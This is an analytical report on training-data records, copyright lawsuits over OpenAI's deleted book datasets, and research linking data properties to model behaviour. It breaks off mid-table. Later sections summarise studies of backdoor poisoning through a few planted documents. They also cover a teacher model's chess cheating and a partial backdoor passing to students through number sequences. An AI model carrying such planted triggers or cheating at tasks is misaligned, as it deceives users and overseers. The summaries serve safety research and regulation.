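OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 shows that a record can be precise and still leave out what matters. It listed each source's size and share of the training mix. Two sources, Books1 and Books2, had 12 billion and 55 billion tokens, and each supplied 8% of the mix. Few developers publish figures like these today. But the paper described both datasets only as "internet-based books corpora", and readers spent years guessing what was in them.

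The books came from LibGen, according to JD Supra's *Privilege Preserved*. In a brief filed in *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), the authors suing OpenAI allege that it called the datasets "LibGen1" and "LibGen2" internally and chose the public names to hide their origin. OpenAI deleted both datasets before the lawsuits began and told the authors so in March 2024. The authors say these are the only training datasets that OpenAI acknowledges deleting.

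The authors wanted to know why. OpenAI first said it had stopped using the data, then claimed that its reasons were covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found that the company's position had "shifted several times" (New York Daily News, 2025), and in November 2025 she ordered it to hand over its lawyers' messages. At a hearing in January, Judge Sidney Stein said the changes were "not a good look" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge*, 2026). He nonetheless reversed the order on 6 February, finding that OpenAI had never disclosed privileged material or changed its view that the legal advice was privileged (MLex, *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge*, 2026). OpenAI's promise not to argue that it believed in good faith that its conduct was legal also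 mattered, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein reverses magistrate judge's ruling on OpenAI's attorney client privilege* (2026).

Discovery established where the books came from and that they were deleted, but the reason for deleting them remains secret. OpenAI now says that its use of shadow libraries in training was very limited and happened years ago. Authors and publishers suing Meta sought more information from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the BitTorrent settings they had used, but Magistrate Judge Hixson refused in September 2026 because he saw too little connection to the claims against Meta (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta*, 2026).

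The news publishers' case also shows that a record of the data and a test of the model can give very different impressions. The publishers counted 10.8 million articles that they say OpenAI and Microsoft took, while OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million user conversations, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Both counts could be right, because copying an article into a corpus and reproducing it for a user are separate acts, which the law may treat differently. The publishers did not regard the training data as sufficient evidence, even for a complaint about training data, and fought for the conversations too. OpenAI resisted on privacy grounds, as *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* explains. The publishers won an order for 88 million further output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New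 York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. The United States (2026) warned him that misunderstanding fair use would hold back creative and scientific progress. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) gives 6 November as the deadline for final replies. According to PPC Land, redactions cover much of what each side considers its strongest material. The litigants therefore know far more about OpenAI's data than regulators or the public can learn from the court file.

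### Cheaper ways to find out

Few authors could afford a lawsuit like *Bartz*, in which the class's lawyers worked about 22,500 hours and incurred nearly $3 million in expenses. Legislators have considered several ways to give copyright owners the information, or its legal equivalent, without a full lawsuit.

The most demanding form of disclosure is an itemised list of every protected work in the corpus. The European Parliament asked for one in March 2026, in a resolution that does not bind the European Commission. Supporters argue that copyright owners cannot license their works or enforce their rights if they don't know which works a developer has used. Developers reply that such a list would show competitors what they train on, which xAI is also arguing against California. They also say that nobody could compile it. Almost every blog post and forum comment has a copyright owner, and there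 is no worldwide register of copyrights. The Works List supports both sides. It shows that an itemised list of books is feasible, but that is because books have identifying numbers and catalogues, which the forum posts in the invented corpus lack.

A developer could instead answer individual requests from copyright owners. The Commission already recommends this for the web domains that developers leave off their public summaries. The developer avoids publishing its whole list, and the owner gets a direct answer about the work they care about. But the owner has to know what to ask, the developer decides how hard to look, and the owner cannot check a "no". Meta's list of nine magazines is a reason to be wary of such answers, even though Meta gave it in a lawsuit, where a false answer can bring penalties.

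The TRAIN Act, a US bill that Senator Peter Welch introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would let copyright owners get a subpoena from a court clerk, without filing a lawsuit, if they believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work. The developer would have to hand over copies of the works or records sufficient to identify them. If it refused, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. Supporters see this as a cheap route for people who can't pay for discovery. The main objections are that no judge would review a request before the subpoena went out, and that owners could send thousands on little more than suspicion. The good-faith requirement would do little to prevent this because owners seeking subpoenas lack evidence.

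A presumption can also operate without a subpoena. In its resolution, the European Parliament asked for a presumption of use where a developer fails to meet its transparency duties. French senators proposed a broader version in a December 2025 bill. Any indication that makes use of a work plausible, including the model's output, would shift the burden of proof to the developer. If the developer of the invented corpus had left a collection of pirated novels off its record, a novelist could show that the model can recount the plot of an obscure book, and the developer would then have to prove that it never copied the book.

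Supporters say this puts the burden on the only party that holds the evidence, and Alsup did something similar when he held the gaps in the evidence against Anthropic. Developers object that they would have to prove a negative, and that a model can learn a plot from reviews. A small developer that did nothing wrong might lose because it did not archive its corpus. The presumption clearly helps oversight in general by rewarding companies for keeping complete records, but it might not reveal anything, because a company could accept the presumption and pay.

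In the UK, the same argument delayed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 for months. The House of Lords, led on this issue by the film director Beeban Kidron, voted repeatedly to make developers tell copyright owners which works they had used. Ministers refused, saying that transparency belonged in a wider reform of copyright and AI. The final Act only required ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report within nine months. In that report, published in March 2026, the government abandoned its earlier preference for an opt-out system like the EU's, which most respondents to its consultation had opposed. It favoured developing best practice on transparency with industry over legislating immediately.

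Getty Images sued Stability AI in the UK over the training of an image generator, but dropped its central claim during the trial in 2025 because it could not show that the training had taken place there. A list of the works used would not have solved this problem, and none of the usual forms of data documentation record where the training computers were located.

### Does liability make developers more secretive?

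Developers have a reason to disclose less when each source they name could lead to a legal claim. Meta's experience is the best evidence that they do. Meta named Books3 in its first Llama paper, and authors used the paper against it in court. In the Llama 2 paper, published eleven days after Kadrey sued, Meta described its data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta must have written most of that paper before the lawsuit, but its lawyers could already see the danger because other authors and artists had sued other AI companies.

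Lawsuits explain OpenAI's secrecy less well. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld all details of GPT-4's dataset at the model's release in March 2023, months before the first authors sued the company. A company might prefer not to mention legal risk, but xAI has also fought disclosure in court mainly by arguing that competitors would benefit, and the wide spread of scores in the transparency index suggests causes other than lawsuits.

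The rulings of June 2025 offer a rough test of whether fear of liability is the main obstacle to disclosure. Two judges found that training on books could be fair use, and one of them, Alsup, also approved of scanning books that the developer had bought. If liability were the main obstacle, developers should since have become more open about material they obtained lawfully, but the EU summaries of 2026 show little sign of this. The evidence is not conclusive, because the rulings came from trial courts and the cases against OpenAI were still undecided when companies wrote their summaries. Still, it suggests that if copyright risk were removed, developers would disclose somewhat more, mostly about books and news, but would keep their data mixtures secret.

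Liability may damage a company's internal records more than its published ones. Regulators can demand records that a company has kept secret, but not those it has deleted. OpenAI deleted the two book datasets and has successfully kept its lawyers' discussions of the deletion from being disclosed. Meta deleted nine terabytes, and the October order does not establish why. Lawyers also took part in Meta's reviews of datasets, which is prudent but makes it easier to claim that the reasons for a decision are privileged.

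One response would be to let developers give a safety regulator a complete record of their training data that copyright owners could not obtain for use in court. Developers would then have less reason to leave out pirated collections. Copyright owners would object, with some justification, that the state was helping to hide evidence of infringement. They could add that nearly everything the public knows about these collections came out through copyright lawsuits.

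### What a safety regulator could use

Copyright owners and safety regulators need different facts about the same corpus. An owner needs to know whether a particular work is in it, where the copy came from and whether anyone gave permission. A regulator worried about dangerous biology needs to know how much hazardous material got through the filters and how often the model trained on it. The owner of a virology textbook could get an answer from the Works List, but the regulator could not tell from it whether any model had trained on the book, let alone how many times. The spreadsheet that Anthropic withdrew would have been far more useful to the regulator.

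The sources that copyright owners uncovered matter for safety in one respect. Shadow libraries hold textbooks and journal articles that publishers keep behind paywalls, so training on SciMag could expose a model to far more specialist biology than training on the open web. A developer could call either corpus "publicly available data". A regulator that learned a company had downloaded such a library would have good reason to ask whether the company trained on the articles and whether it filtered out the hazardous ones. The discovery would help the regulator choose which model to inspect, but it would come too late for most models. For example, Anthropic downloaded LibGen in 2021, and the public learned the details in 2025.

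Copyright remedies can also destroy evidence that an auditor would want. The *Bartz* settlement requires Anthropic to destroy its pirated copies of class members' books. That is reasonable for the authors, but it would leave less evidence for anyone who later wanted to test the company's statement about its commercial models. Courts could reduce this conflict by requiring developers to keep a catalogue of what they destroy, listing each file's title and checksum and the training runs that used it. The catalogue would contain none of the authors' prose, and both copyright owners and safety regulators could use it.

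## Which properties of training data predict how a model behaves?

Anthropic has not published its comparisons of models trained on more or fewer books, but other researchers have published similar experiments. In the simplest design, they train two models from scratch, changing only one property of the data, and measure how the models differ. If the difference is large and consistent, a regulator could learn something about a model from a provenance record that states that property.

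Training from scratch is expensive, so these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Most of the controlled experiments below used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights.

### Repetition and memorisation

A model that has memorised a passage can reproduce it, which matters for copyright, privacy and the interpretation of test scores. The number of times a passage appears in the corpus has the best-documented effect on memorisation of any property a provenance record could include.

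Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on Google's original C4 dataset and two on versions with more duplicates removed. C4's makers had already removed some duplicates, but one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still appeared 61,036 times. Each model generated 100,000 passages without a prompt, and the researchers measured the share of tokens that belonged to a string of 50 or more copied from the training data. After one pass through the data, the share was 1.9% for the model trained on the original C4 and 0.19% and 0.14% for the other two. This measure doesn't distinguish a copied phone number from a copied advertisement, so it doesn't show how harmful the copying is.

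In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50 tokens. They mainly tested the four GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on a public dataset called the Pile. Memorisation rose with the logarithm of the model's size, of the number of copies of the passage in the training data, and of the length of the prompt. A model ten times as large completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. The largest model completed 33% after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after a prompt of 450.

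Those percentages are high because the researchers chose many repeated passages. To check that the models were not just guessing predictable text, they also tested GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the same passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

An auditor who can query a model but doesn't have its training data will miss memorised passages that appear only after a long, exact prompt. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a proper privacy audit probably requires prompting the model with its own training data. Having the data makes this test more sensitive, which supports using records to supplement inspection of the model.

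Some models generate a passage that appears ten times in the corpus about a thousand times as often as one that appears once. But the effect of repetition varies between models. Carlini and colleagues found that a GPT-Neo model memorised 53.6% of passages with 100 copies, while a model of similar size from the T5 family, which learns by filling in gaps, memorised 3.5%. The largest OPT model they tested, with 66 billion parameters, memorised less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and used a somewhat different corpus, and the researchers could not tell which of these explained the result.

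In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test. They inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into a corpus of web text and chose at random how often each would appear, from zero to 256 times. Randomising matters because the passages that people copy most often may also be the easiest to memorise. The eight main models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with or without the insertions.

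The same number of copies led to less memorisation in the larger corpus. The finished model had not memorised insertions that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. The larger models memorised passages after fewer repetitions.

To predict memorisation, a regulator would therefore need the number of copies, the total size of the corpus and the order in which the model saw the data. Reflection fixed that order in advance for Beam, so a record could include it. For the invented corpus, the regulator would know that training on the forum posts five times raises the risk and that the other 12 trillion tokens lower it. The regulator could not calculate a memorisation rate, because the *Hubble* experiments stop at 500 billion tokens.

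Wei and colleagues also measured benchmark contamination. A single copy of a test question in the corpus raised scores on three of the tests, but the models mostly did no better on questions they had not seen.

### Which books a model memorises

Work on whole books shows that a list of sources can reveal little about memorisation. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection that Meta named in its first Llama paper. They chose half the books at random and picked the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

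The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each point they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Multiplying so many fractions normally gives a tiny number. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, p would be only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%. As a check, they tested books published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

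The results varied widely. The table gives the share of each book that lies in passages with a probability of at least 1%. The training data for all three models included Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

*Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. A complete and accurate record would show that both books were in all three corpora, but not that one model had memorised almost all of the other book and almost none of *Sandman Slim*. Most of the 200 books were closer to *Sandman Slim*. Popular books may be memorised more because quotations and pirated copies appear across the web. If so, a record that counted copies across the whole corpus would predict memorisation better than one that only listed Books3. Such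 a count might not explain the differences between models, since newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones of similar size.

Commercial models with safeguards can also reproduce books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted long, nearly exact passages from four such models, though most of their attempts recovered a tenth of a book or less.

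Different companies' models also tend to memorise the same parts of the same books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) compared three commercial models and found that the amount of text that could be extracted from each book was strongly correlated across them, at 0.90 or more. The paper attributes this mainly to shared training data. Of its 81 test books, 80 were in Books3 or LibGen, and most of the extracted passages were missing from two large collections of web text. The correlation is consistent with the variation that Cooper and colleagues found, because one model can memorise far more of each book than another even when both memorise the same books most. Training data may therefore predict which works are most likely to be memorised better than how much of them a particular model has memorised.

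### Removing a dangerous subject

For a safety regulator, the most relevant experiments remove a subject from the training corpus and test whether the model can still answer questions about it. *Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed of these. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They tested two filters. The strict one discarded any document containing at least two of about 6,000 blocked terms, while the lenient one used a classifier to determine what to discard.

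The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to dangerous work but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

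| Filter in main stage, then final stage | Multiple choice | Harder version | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict, strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict, lenient | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Lenient, lenient | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Lenient, strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

On the harder version, filtering reduced the models' scores to about the level of guessing, with little effect on general knowledge. The four combinations gave similar results, even though the strict filter removed nearly twice as many documents from the final stage as the lenient one. This suggests that a record might not need to include every detail of a filter for a regulator to predict its effect, provided the filter was about as thorough as these. All four erred on the side of removing too much, so the results don't show what a weak filter would do.

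The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on scientific papers about the subject. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Even training on Wikipedia articles undid one such safeguard, but it did not affect the filtered models. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many and that someone might find a better method.

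The filter did not stop the models from using information in a prompt. Given a paper's abstract along with a question about it, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. A record of the filter can therefore help predict which questions a model can answer unaided, but not what it can do with a search engine. The researchers reply that a person with the same search engine could find the information without the model. That argument is reasonable for a fact in a single abstract, but weaker for a task that requires combining many papers, which these questions did not test.

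In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried something similar on a wider range of weapons. They used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch. On a test of harmful capabilities, the margin by which accuracy exceeded guessing fell by 33%, while useful abilities held up. An unofficial summary of the paper reports that accuracy itself fell only from 33.7% to about 30.8%. If guessing scores 25%, the margin shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model had little harmful knowledge to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that have a lot.

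Filtering may work better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, instead of whole documents. This increased the computing needed to reach a given standard in medicine by a factor that grew with model size and reached 7,000 for a model with 1.8 billion parameters. If the trend continues, filtering should have an even greater effect on frontier models, but they are far larger than 1.8 billion parameters.

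Two models trained on the same filtered corpus can differ greatly in how much further training it takes to restore the filtered knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) suppressed medical knowledge by combining filtering with gradient ascent, a training step that makes a model worse at predicting chosen text, and alternating these steps with ordinary pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as much further training on medical text as a model that had only been filtered before it caught up with an unfiltered model. A record of the corpus alone would not show this difference. It might even mislead, because gradient ascent requires examples of the unwanted text. A regulator who saw those examples listed as training data could conclude that the developer had taught the model the subject it was suppressing.

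Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences, also rely on filtering. The makers of Evo 2, a genome model, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), further training on the excluded genomes can improve some of the abilities that caused concern. Nobody knows how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so the filter's effect is unclear.

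Commercial developers disclose too little for outsiders to apply any of these results to their models. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". *Deep Ignorance* lists several developers that mention such filtering and notes that none explains precisely what it removed, how much, by what method or with what effect. The effect would be the most useful of these details to a regulator, because a developer that has trained even a small model with and without the filter has already measured it.

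### Toxic text

Removing toxic text, such as insults and hate speech, from training data does not reliably make a model polite, even though removing text about a subject can leave a model ignorant of it. In an early test, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) applied toxicity filters of different strengths to the Pile and C4 and trained models on the results. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data generated the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising it, which is a drawback for a company that wants to use the model as a moderator.

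*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that the benefit can reverse later in development. The researchers trained models with under 2 billion parameters on varying amounts of toxic text. More toxic text made the raw models more toxic, but it also gave them a clearer internal representation of toxicity, separate from other concepts, which made the toxicity easier to remove in post-training. Too much toxic text could weaken this advantage, and the researchers did not establish the best amount.

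A regulator who reads that a developer removed toxic text can predict how the model behaves after pretraining, but not how it behaves when customers use it, because whether the removal helps or hurts depends on how the developer trained the model afterwards. A record would need to cover post-training as well, and even then the regulator would have only a few small experiments to base a prediction on.

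*Deep Ignorance* offers an explanation for the difference between toxicity and biology. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a model that never sees them can't easily work it out. Tendencies such as being rude or trying to help with harmful requests don't depend on specific facts, so a model can have them without having read any particular document. It may also need some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. The researchers call this speculation, but they did test models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content. Those models were not consistently harder to corrupt through further training than unfiltered ones.

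The distinction suggests that records will be more useful for predicting a model's knowledge than its behavioral tendencies. For the invented corpus, the biology filter would be meaningful evidence about the model's knowledge of pathogens, but an equally thorough toxicity filter would be much weaker evidence about whether the model insults its users.

### Text about how AI systems behave

A more recent experiment shows that pretraining data can affect propensities. The web contains many stories and warnings about AI systems that deceive or harm people, and a model trained on them might learn to expect such behaviour of AI systems, including itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI.

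Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions) made the models behave worse on the researchers' tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

The apparent conflict with the research on toxicity, where bad examples could be useful in the end, may come from how the training data was changed. Tice and colleagues mostly varied what they added, while the toxicity filters removed data. A model may learn a tendency from many examples of it more readily than it loses one when examples are removed. The subject of the examples matters too. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether adding synthetic documents with false biology would confuse the model, and found that this often increased its score on the biology test instead.

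The fall from 45% to 9% is probably larger than the difference between two commercial corpora would produce, because the researchers deliberately increased the amount of text on one subject. Commercial developers may also do far more post-training, which could weaken the effect further. Still, the result shows that a small, identifiable part of a corpus can shape how a model acts, so a record that counted documents about AI and classified how they portray it could be useful. None of the standard forms covers this. An auditor who had the corpus could produce the count, but deciding whether a novel portrays its robot favourably would take a classifier and some judgement.

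### The mixture

Developers already use one property of their data, the mixture, to predict a large model's loss before training it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and developers average this over text the model has not seen.

Ye and colleagues proposed a widely cited formula in *Data Mixing Laws* (2024). *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) describes it as a representative law that models loss as a function of the mixture. For a corpus with M sources, the formula is:

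Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁r₁ + tᵢ₂r₂ + … + tᵢₘrₘ)

- Lᵢ is the predicted loss on one kind of test text, i, such as biology papers.
- r₁, r₂ and so on are the shares of training drawn from each source. They add up to 1.
- cᵢ is the part of the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove.
- kᵢ sets the size of the part that the mixture can change.
- tᵢ₁, tᵢ₂ and so on describe how each source affects the loss on test text i. A negative number means that more of the source lowers the loss.
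- exp is the exponential function, the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets.

Suppose a developer has only two sources, web text and biology papers, and has estimated these invented values:

Loss on biology papers = 1.8 + 1.2 × exp(−0.1 × web share − 3 × biology share)

Loss on web text = 2.4 + 0.6 × exp(−0.8 × web share + 0.1 × biology share)

With 90% web text and 10% biology papers, the first exponent is −0.09 − 0.30 = −0.39. Its exponential is 0.677, so the predicted loss on biology papers is 1.8 + 1.2 × 0.677 = 2.61. The last column converts this loss into the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token.

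| Biology share | Loss on biology papers | Loss on web text | Typical probability, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.89 | 2.67 | 5.6% |
| 10% | 2.61 | 2.69 | 7.3% |
| 20% | 2.41 | 2.72 | 9.0% |

A larger share of biology text in the training data makes the model better at predicting biology papers and slightly worse at predicting web text. The developer decides how much each kind of text matters and chooses the shares that give the lowest weighted average prediction error.

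To estimate the values, a developer trains small models on several mixtures, records their losses and fits the formula to the results. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, explains that some methods then assume that the best mixture for a small model is also the best for a large one. The small runs can take a lot of computing. *Chameleon* (2025) reports that the method of Ye and colleagues uses four model sizes and 20 mixtures, and describes an alternative that needs about a hundredth of the computing. In a test, a model with 684 million parameters predicted books and web pages better when trained on the alternative's mixture, but predicted scientific papers and code better when trained on the mixture from Ye and colleagues. The comparison was not quite fair to Ye and colleagues, who had chosen their mixture for a different dataset.

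Other researchers have found the predictions less precise than the formula makes them look. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, found that existing methods estimated their values inaccurately, which helped explain why no method worked consistently well. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compared models trained on mixtures chosen using different laws, and a newer law beat the exponential one in all four settings. The researchers disagree about how to improve a useful tool, but none of them doubts that the mixture affects loss.

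A more basic problem for a safety regulator is that these laws predict loss, not harm. A lower loss on biology papers could mean that a model has learned the vocabulary, the style of an abstract, or a dangerous technique. An average over many papers also hides the few that matter. In the example above, raising the share of biology papers from zero to 0.1% lowers the predicted loss on biology by only 0.003. In the invented corpus, 0.1% would be 12 billion tokens, about 40 times as much text as *Deep Ignorance* used to try to restore its models' missing knowledge. The exact figures depend on the invented values, but a small quantity of hazardous text is likely to have little effect on any prediction of average loss.

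To use the law, a regulator would need both the shares and the estimated values, which only the developer's small training runs can supply. A confidential file could include those runs, much as the Allen Institute published its experiments with tiny models for Olmo 3.

### Attempts to predict risk directly

Some newer research measures benchmark scores, which are closer than loss to what a regulator cares about. The study that proposed the capacity-aware law did this for its mixtures, using models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active at a time. A developer could in principle fit the same kind of law to a test of dangerous knowledge. It would have to train models on different amounts of hazardous text, as *Deep Ignorance* did, but with many more amounts and model sizes.

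Researchers have made the most progress in predicting the risk of memorisation, because they can count both the copies in the corpus and the copied passages in the output. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem for fine-tuning, a later stage in which a developer trains an existing model on a smaller dataset. For dangerous subjects, the measurements in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* are the closest to a law, since they relate a filter's effect to the model's size. However, they cover ability in medicine, and researchers would have to show that they also hold for pathogens.

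Scale makes extrapolation harder because it increases some risks and reduces others. Larger models memorise more from the same data, but filtering seems to limit them more, so a regulator could not apply a single correction for size to everything in a record. Its best option may be to require developers to run small experiments on their own data and report the results alongside the record.

The disclosure laws do not require such experiments, and they require developers to disclose few of the properties that the published experiments tested. The table assumes that a developer answers every compulsory question truthfully and discloses nothing else.

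| Property | Measured effect | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies, and their timing | More copies mean more memorisation, especially late in training; a larger corpus dilutes the effect (Wei and colleagues) | No | No |
| Removal of a dangerous subject | Knowledge of biology fell to about the level of guessing on the harder test, but the model could still use information in a prompt (*Deep Ignorance*) | Only a general approach to selecting from large public datasets | In general terms, as cleaning and its purpose |
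| Share of toxic text | More toxic text makes the raw model more toxic, but can make the toxicity easier to remove later (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*) | No share; removal only if the text is illegal | No share; any removal in general terms |
| Text about how AI behaves | Adding text about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9% (Tice and colleagues) | Use of synthetic data and the model that generated it, but not the subject | Use of synthetic data, but not the subject |
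| Mixture | Predicts average loss on each kind of text, but not harm | Names of large public datasets, but not exact shares | No |

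## When does a true description of the data fail to predict the model?

Even if the law required developers to disclose every property in that table, and the developer of the invented corpus did so accurately, a regulator could still misjudge the model. Harmful behaviour can come from documents that are too few or too innocent-looking to stand out, or from parts of training that involve no documents.

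### Planted documents

Data poisoning means planting documents in a corpus so that the trained model acquires a chosen flaw. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The flaw was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In this case, the trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish.

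The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. In the invented corpus, 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each would be about 0.000002% of the total. That corpus is about 46 times as large as the biggest one in the experiment, so 250 documents might not be enough.

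The developer would not know about the planted documents, so its record could be honest. In a complete list of documents, they would make up about one entry in 35 million, and every detail in those entries could be correct. Their sources might not look suspicious either. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text outsiders add to ordinary web pages can survive crawling and filters like those the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3, in which case the record would correctly name a legitimate website.

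How much of the danger reaches users is less clear. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours and did not check whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Graf and colleagues planted text favouring one company over a rival, then trained their models to follow ordinary instructions. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the planted preference, while the largest models kept under 15%.

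General damage to a model follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a larger share of the data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. Their results roughly fit this formula:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the corrupted share of the data, and Δ is the relative rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss). The values of C and a changed with model size and training length, so a regulator who knew only the corrupted share could not calculate the damage. For a backdoor, the share would be the wrong figure to ask for.

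An auditor with the whole corpus could search it for odd repeated phrases, but might not know what to look for. Querying the model has a similar weakness, because ordinary tests do not include a backdoor's trigger. Poisoning is therefore a good reason to distrust clean test results as well as a clean record. A detailed record would be more useful once someone had discovered a backdoor. The developer could then trace the planted documents, identify which of its other models had trained on them, and warn others who had copied the same pages.

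### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Half a trillion tokens of the invented corpus came from another AI model and may carry that model's traits. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it may choose the cat.

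More worrying tendencies can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat at a chess game that it could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before this training. Students trained on numbers from teachers without this tendency tried in at most 7.3%. The researchers also transferred part of a backdoor. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student did so for 23.5% of such prompts, although its training data contained neither names nor French.

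In the chess experiment, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely next tokens. These probabilities contain more information than the numbers themselves, so an archive of the text would omit part of what the student learned from. Text alone was enough to teach a simpler skill, counting letters, and the student's accuracy on that task rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

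Cloud and colleagues found that a trait passed between models built on the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They argue that two models with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways, so when the student adjusts its weights to imitate the teacher's numbers, it also moves towards the teacher's other habits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also states that the models must share their starting weights.

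Newer experiments suggest that a shared starting point between teacher and student usually strengthens the effect but is not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal. They compared each student's probability of naming that animal with that of control students. The control students were trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

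| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
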